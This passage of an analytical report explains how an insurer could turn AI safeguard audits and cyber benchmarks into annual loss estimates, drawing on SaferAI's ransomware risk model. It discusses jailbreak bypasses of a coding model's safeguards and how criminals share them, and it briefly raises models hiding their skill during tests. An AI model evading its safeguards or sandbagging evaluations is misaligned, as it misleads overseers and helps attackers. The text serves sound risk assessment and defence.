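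With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulation's results for the total fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a factor of about 200. The most likely value was about $103 million, rising to $196 million for AI that solves every task. The $102 million baseline comes from simple multiplication instead of the simulation, so its closeness to the $103 million doesn't show that AI makes no difference.

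The nine human experts estimated much more uplift than the simulated ones. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but some simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Their estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps because one model played all the roles, and sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI. The humans made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

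With the AI of late 2025, estimated harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. The other reason is a flaw in the estimates. Where the baseline had a long tail of high values, the simulated experts often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. The insurer should not take these two results as evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

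Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as deciding which step of an attack to defend first. That is reasonable for the ransomware scenario, where the results can be checked against human estimates. For the other eight scenarios, a single expert reviewed the simulated estimates for implausible values.

### Which audit finding changes which parameter

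The method uses benchmarks because they cost little to run and can be used to compare many models. Red-team results are more informative, but they describe one model and soon go out of date. The insurer, however, is concerned with one product for the next six months and already has an auditor testing it. Murray and colleagues accept that red-teaming, incident reports and uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without AI, could also serve as key risk indicators.

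The table below matches the parameters with findings from an audit of the coding model. The matches are judgements, and no single finding determines a parameter.

| Audit finding | Parameter it changes | What the insurer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of private targets the model exploits with safeguards off | Success at getting in | Evidence that the targets resemble policyholders' systems |
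| Results on a simulated network | Success at the later steps | An allowance for defenders who respond to alarms |
| Cost and time of a successful run | Attempts per attacker | An estimate of what else limits a gang, such as the risk of arrest |
| Skill that testers needed to get a working exploit | Number of attackers | An estimate of how many criminals have that skill and would use it |
| Ability to find valuable files or destroy backups | Harm per success | Claims data on the size of losses |
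| Exploits obtained with safeguards on, and the time the company takes to block a bypass | Access to the model's capabilities | Evidence on how criminals share bypasses and which other models they can use |
| Signs that the model recognised tests or hid its skill | All of them, by widening the ranges | A second estimate that allows for hidden skill |

The number of attackers is the easiest parameter to get wrong, because an audit can measure how much skill an attack requires but not how many people want to attack. Several of the human experts doubted that a model that writes exploits for beginners would create more ransomware gangs. They pointed out that the main barrier to joining the business is not technical. For example, the ransomware supplier LockBit asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a supplier, using old ransomware code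 that anyone can obtain.

### A separate parameter for safeguards

The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI model's dangerous capabilities because they have either bypassed its safeguards or altered an open-weight model. Its risk estimates therefore apply to cases where safeguards fail completely. Murray and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that determined attackers could get past the safeguards of even the leading models. They suggest that later versions could multiply these estimates by the probability that an attacker gets access.

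That factor needs care, because criminals who don't get access can still attack without AI. If *a* is the share of attempts in which the criminal has access:

**chance of success = a × success with full access + (1 − a) × baseline success**

Suppose that full access would raise the chance of creating working malware from 25%, as in the pilot, to 50%, and that 10% of groups get access. The overall chance is then 27.5%. Multiplying 10% by 50% gives only 5%, which leaves out the groups that succeed without access.

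The audit's rate of 4 exploits in 100 targets also reflects the model's skill, so the insurer can't use it as the value of *a*. A better estimate is 4 divided by the number of targets the model can exploit with safeguards off, which gives 5% if that number is 80 and about 67% if it is 6. This assumes that the tests with safeguards off showed the model's full skill.

The value of *a* can change suddenly if someone publishes a working bypass. Its importance depends on what else criminals can use, such as an equally capable open-weight model.

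### Indicators that newer models have outgrown

In the study, "AI of late 2025" meant one model that solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks it attempted and another that solved 12.5% of BountyBench. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since solved the Zero Energy range, so they are very probably too capable for at least the easier of the two benchmarks to measure. Once a model solves every task, its score no longer shows how far its ability exceeds what the hardest task requires, and the experts' curve goes no further than that score.

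A reader who commented on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* similarly doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI replied that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach, and that it was working on adding cyber ranges, transcript analysis and incident trackers. These would be better indicators, but experts would have to estimate a new curve for each one. Until then, the insurer could treat the estimates for AI that solves every task as a rough minimum for what attackers with full access to the newest models could do.

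Scores are also hard to convert into a "hardest task", even for a model that has not outgrown the benchmark. The best BountyBench system in the study had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder tasks, so its abilities were patchier than the experts were asked to assume, as real models' abilities are.

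### Steps that no benchmark measures

Neither benchmark tests phishing or ransom negotiation, yet the scenario with the largest increase, phishing by amateurs, depends on them. The researchers used Cybench for negotiation because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the victim's files, which might affect the payment, but this connection is very indirect.

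Murray and colleagues acknowledge the gap and rely on experts to infer one skill from another. That inference is less safe than it used to be. Some of the experts observed that models good at coding used to be good at writing too, but newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at technical work without being much more persuasive. An auditor can fill part of the gap, for example by testing how many people click on the model's phishing emails in an authorised exercise. If the policy covers losses from phishing, the insurer should pay for that test instead of relying on hacking scores.

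### Steps that depend on each other

The study's experts estimate the probability of each of the nine steps on the assumption that the attacker has completed the previous one. Multiplying these probabilities therefore does not assume that the steps are independent, and the product reflects that an attacker skilled enough to get in is more likely to complete the remaining steps.

If attacks succeed more often, more criminals will probably try them, but the model does not connect the number of attackers with the success rate. It also leaves out most of what defenders might do in response, such as using AI to find and fix flaws first. The first omission makes the estimates too low, the second makes them too high, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

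An error in the tests could affect every step. Suppose the AI model hides some of its skill, and the experts therefore estimate each of the nine steps at 95% of its true value. The estimate for the whole attack is then 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its true value. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance of such hidden skill to the risk model as a common cause, and they expect it to matter more than any other parameter.

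### The charge of false precision

A figure such as $103 million is more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Risk.net reports in *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says* that Jack Jones, who designed FAIR, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. A range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion shows the uncertainty, and the insurer should ask for it first.

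The reader who commented on SaferAI's post guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling it. This may be true for experts who know a lot about a particular AI model, since they can consider evidence that the parameters leave out. But if one expert answers "$50 million" and another "$500 million", the insurer can't tell from those answers why they disagree. If the experts write down their estimates of the parameters, they may find that they disagree only about the number of gangs, which they can investigate. An insurer could ask for both kinds of estimate and look for the cause whenever they differ widely.

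### Comparisons with other work and with real attacks

Few other groups have published anything comparable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a small number of publications as the foundation of the field, and SaferAI's researchers wrote several of them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for AI cyber risk, with benchmarks and red-teaming as evidence, but it aims to set thresholds for acceptable risk. In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum asks companies to specify the attacker, the techniques and the likely impact, and to find the bottlenecks where AI would help most. This resembles the first two steps of SaferAI's method.

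Murray and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents where attackers had tried to use AI. Rodriguez's team identified the steps that took at least a tenth of an attack's resources and measured how much AI reduced the cost of those steps. Costs may be easier to measure in an audit than probabilities, because the auditor can record the hours and money that each exploit took, but they are harder to turn into a number of successful attacks.

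Methods that agree could still all be wrong, so SaferAI also wants to test its predictions against events. It plans to publish forecasts before an uplift study begins and compare them with the results, and to watch for changes in real crime. The ransomware model predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, and the researchers think the rise should be large enough for companies that track criminals to notice. If gangs have access to such models and no rise appears, the estimates of uplift are probably too high. A rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models, defences and criminals' habits are all changing at once. The insurer can contribute evidence by recording, for each claim, how the attacker got in and whether investigators found signs of AI use.

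## A worked example from test result to annual loss

The coding company releases version 4.2 of its model, and the insurer's auditor tests the safeguards again. In 300 attempts, no tester gets past them. The insurer wants to use that result to estimate an annual loss. Every figure below is illustrative unless a source is named.

Without useful AI, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year to break into the systems of the insurer's policyholders. They succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs $400,000. That makes 50 successes and a baseline loss of $20 million a year. With full AI help, each group makes 30 attempts a year and succeeds 8% of the time, which raises the total to 120 successes and a loss of $48 million.

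Only groups that get past the safeguards have that help. If *g* is their share:

**expected loss = (1 − g) × $20 million + g × $48 million = $20 million × (1 + 1.4g)**

Suppose each group tries 10 times to get past the safeguards, and has full use of the model all year if one try works. Then:

**g = 1 − (1 − bypass rate per try)¹⁰**

| Assumption (illustrative) | Bypass rate per try | g | Annual loss |
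|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 tests were independent (upper bound) | 1.0% | 9.5% | $22.7 million |
| The 300 tests were 30 templates with 10 variants each (upper bound) | 5.3% | 42% | $31.8 million |
| Someone finds one bypass and shares it, or the weights are open | Not relevant | 100% | $48 million |

The auditor saw no bypass in either of the first two cases, but the extra loss from AI is more than four times as large in the second. Both figures are pessimistic bounds. If the insurer treats every bypass rate as equally likely before the tests, the average losses are $20.9 million in the first case and $24.2 million in the second. The insurer should base its price on these averages and use the bounds to see how wrong the price could be.

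The 42% also applies only if a criminal's ten tries use ten different methods. If variants of one template tend to fail together for the auditor, they will for criminals too. For a group that only rewords one request, *g* is closer to 15% and the loss is about $24 million.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published parallel to this calculation. It adds the time testers take to evade the safeguards to the time an attack would take without them. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded model has a 10% chance of success after 20 days, and evading the safeguards takes 15 days. The attacker then needs 35 days for the same chance, and many attackers will not bother. This is more realistic than *g*, which treats every group as either shut out or fully equipped. But Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is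 hard to make where a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and a criminal may need only one working exploit.

### Which assumption matters most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the answer moves. This one starts from the $31.8 million case.

| Input (illustrative) | Starting value | Lower value and loss | Higher value and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 25: $15.9 million | 100: $63.5 million |
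| Loss per success | $400,000 | $200,000: $15.9 million | $800,000: $63.5 million |
| Tries per group to get past the safeguards | 10 | 1: $21.5 million | 50: $46.2 million |
| Correlation between variants | 0.5 | 0: $22.7 million | 1: $37.7 million |
| Success rate with AI | 8% | 6%: $26.7 million | 12%: $41.8 million |
| Attempts per group with AI | 30 | 20: $25.0 million | 40: $38.5 million |

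The number of groups and the loss per success affect the total most, because they multiply everything, including the $20 million unrelated to AI. The audit measures neither, and both are hard to determine. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) anchors a similar model to an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of that estimate.

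The extra loss from AI depends most on whether criminals share a bypass. Sharing raises it from $2.7 million to $28 million, even if the 300 tests were independent. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of finding a universal bypass varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. For models on which they found none, they reported a minimum cost instead of calling the model secure. When criminals share a bypass, only the first group has to pay the cost of finding it.

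The $48 million estimate is based on the bypass working all year. If the company closes it within a month, it adds about $2.1 million to the $22.7 million case, so the speed of repair is worth measuring. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards and found that risk took three months to cross their limit, which made a one-month repair fast enough. But their parameters were examples, and their attackers needed at least two weeks per attempt, while a criminal with a working exploit may need only an afternoon.

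With open weights, the company can't repair anything. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API and can be higher for open weights, because people can retrain the model and build it into attack tools. With a factor of 1.5, the extra loss would be 50% larger and the total would be $62 million.

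Criminals may already get equally good help from other models. If 60% of the groups do, the loss is $36.8 million before the coding model is released. The model adds $4.7 million if *g* is 42% among the remaining groups. The insurer has to charge for the whole $41.5 million, but the coding company could prevent only the $4.7 million that its model adds.

### When a further test is worth its price

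Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, define the value of information as the expected reduction in the cost of a decision:

**value of information = expected cost of the best decision now − average expected cost of the best decision after each possible result**

The net value is this figure minus the price of the test. Suppose the insurer can buy an emergency patching service for $6 million a year that would prevent all the extra loss from AI. For simplicity, suppose also that *g* is either 9.5% or 42%, with equal probability. The extra loss is then $2.7 million or $11.8 million, or $7.2 million on average. Without another test, the insurer buys the service.

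A perfect test would let the insurer skip the service half the time and bear $2.7 million instead. Its average cost would fall to $4.3 million, so a test is worth at most $1.7 million. A test that gives the right answer 90% of the time is worth about $1.2 million. If that test costs $400,000, the insurer has a net saving of about $800,000.

The insurer would never buy the service at $15 million and would always buy it at $2 million. At either price, the test is worth nothing, however accurate it is, because no result could change the decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies and argues that an evaluation has value only through a repair that depends on it. In the deployment it describes, findings arrived every fortnight but the production system changed only three times, which may reflect a policy of bundling changes. Before paying for monthly tests,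 an insurer should still ask how often the coding company ships repairs.

The insurer should pay for new templates, not more variants. If another 2,700 variants of the same 30 templates produce no bypass, the upper bound on the loss falls only from $31.8 million to $31.1 million. If 300 new templates produce no bypass, it falls to about $22.3 million.

Neither test rules out a bypass that nobody has thought of yet. To find new bypasses, Clymer and colleagues recommend that the red team keep searching after release, including on black markets, where it can buy them as a criminal would. The insurer could pay for a modest search of this kind and time how long the company takes to close each bypass found.

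Murray and colleagues likewise advise focusing effort where it could most change the uncertainty about risk. They expect this to favour quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, over probabilities. In this example, the insurer's own claims files are probably its cheapest source of information, and they could improve the figures for attempts and losses without another request to the model.

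### What a loss limit would change

Suppose the insurer will accept a loss of at most $25 million a year. The model passes if the 300 tests were independent and fails if they came from 30 templates, so the insurer can't tell whether it passes unless the auditor reports the number of templates.

The insurer can also work backwards from the $25 million limit. To stay under it, *g* must be no more than 18%, which means a bypass rate of at most about 1.9% per try. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes 153 independent tests without a bypass. The 30 templates, with ten variants each, are equivalent to only about 55 independent tests, so the auditor could have known before starting that the design was too weak.

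At a limit of $35 million, both bounds pass and only a shared bypass fails. At $50 million, nothing in the example fails. At $20 million, even a model that almost never helps criminals fails. A limit on the extra loss the model causes avoids this problem because it excludes losses from crime that would happen anyway.

California's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, so it would not help this insurer. In the example, AI help causes 70 more break-ins in a year, each costing only $400,000. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* criticizes companies' safety frameworks for the same reason, since they typically focus on one large event, although cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. The paper suggests that the EU's Code of Practice could be read more broadly.

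According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, the AI developer Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks. If the groups in the example keep their budgets the same, AI cuts each group's cost per successful attack by a factor of 2.4. The model would be far below Magic's threshold, but it would still more than double the insurer's losses.

A limit on average loss has the opposite weakness, since it can hide a rare disaster. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters about self-spreading malware. When they assumed that AI makes elite exploit-writing skills widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The insurer therefore needs a separate limit for its worst year.

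### When an update voids the result

Suppose the company releases version 4.3 with the same safeguards but better hacking skills, so that full help now raises the success rate to 12% instead of 8%. The loss with full access rises from $48 million to $72 million. Even if *g* stays at 9.5%, the expected loss rises from $22.7 million to $24.9 million, just under the insurer's limit, and retesting only the safeguards would not reveal the increase.

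Retraining can also change safeguards unevenly. Timm and colleagues compared two versions of one model and found that the newer version had none of the universal bypasses for biological threats they had found in the older one. An auditor who retested only biology would have reported an improvement, even though the newer version had about as many universal bypasses as the older one, or more, in the other four areas tested, including cyberattacks.

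The $22.7 million figure is therefore valid only as long as the audit record is. The release of a new open-weight model of similar skill should also invalidate it, because criminals can then get the help elsewhere. The claims data on baseline losses remain useful in all these cases.

### Comparison with the published ransomware scenario

The small-business ransomware scenario of Murray and colleagues has the same structure as the example, but its inputs are very different.

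| Input without AI | Worked example (illustrative) | Ransomware scenario | Range in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group a year | 20 | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Success rate | 5% | 6.4% | Given only for each step |
| Loss per success | $400,000 | $815,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million for recovery alone |
| Annual loss | $20 million | About $102 million | Not given for the baseline |

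The example's numbers of groups and attempts are both outside the published ranges, and they imply an income too low for professional gangs. Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, so each success brings in about $165,000. A group in the example has one success a year. If it had ten members, each would earn $16,500 before costs, about half of the $30,000 salary that Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian cyber professional. The example therefore describes part-timers or groups of one or two people.

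The published inputs are partly inconsistent. Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts after weighing three estimates: 150 from the work ten people could do, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the regular income a gang would need to stay motivated. The last two assume that about 10% of attacks succeed, but the final model uses 6.4%. At that rate, the known successes would imply nearly 550 attempts instead of 350. Changing the success rate is therefore a reason to reconsider the number of attempts as well.

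In the published scenario, the AI of late 2025 mainly raises the success rate, while in the worked example it also increases the number of attempts by 50%. A defence that limits repeated attempts would therefore help much more in the worked example.

The appendix gives 1.6% as the most likely success rate for a whole attack with the AI of late 2025, well below the 6.4% baseline, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 6.4% is a product of most likely values, while the 1.6% is the peak of a skewed distribution that runs from 0.4% to 15%. The gap therefore does not mean that AI has made attackers worse.

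The example's figure for full AI help, 2.4 times the baseline, is probably too low for the newest models. A crude calculation that multiplies the simulated experts' most likely values for AI that solves every benchmark task, and counts only recovery costs, gives about 5.7 times the baseline. This would raise the three losses from $22.7 million, $31.8 million and $48 million to about $29 million, $59 million and $114 million. The loss estimates would then depend as much on the figure for full AI help as on the test of the safeguards.

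### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. What did the testers count: requests, targets or whole campaigns? Check that the estimate gives criminals a realistic number of tries.
2. How many of the tests were independent? Ask for the number of templates, especially if nobody found a bypass.
3. Is each input an average or an upper bound?
4. What would the loss be if everyone had the same bypass, and how long did the company take to close the last one?
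5. Does the baseline assume no AI, or the other models that criminals can already use?
6. Where do the number of attackers and the loss per success come from? Halve and double each of them.
7. Do the inputs make sense together? Work out what one attacker would earn in a year.
8. Did the estimate of full AI help come from tests with the safeguards off? If not, it may count the safeguards twice.
9. Does the loss limit apply to one incident or a whole year, and to the total or only the extra loss from AI?
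10. Which version did the auditor test, and has anything changed since?
11. What would the reader do differently if the answer were twice as high? If nothing, a more precise estimate isn't worth paying for.
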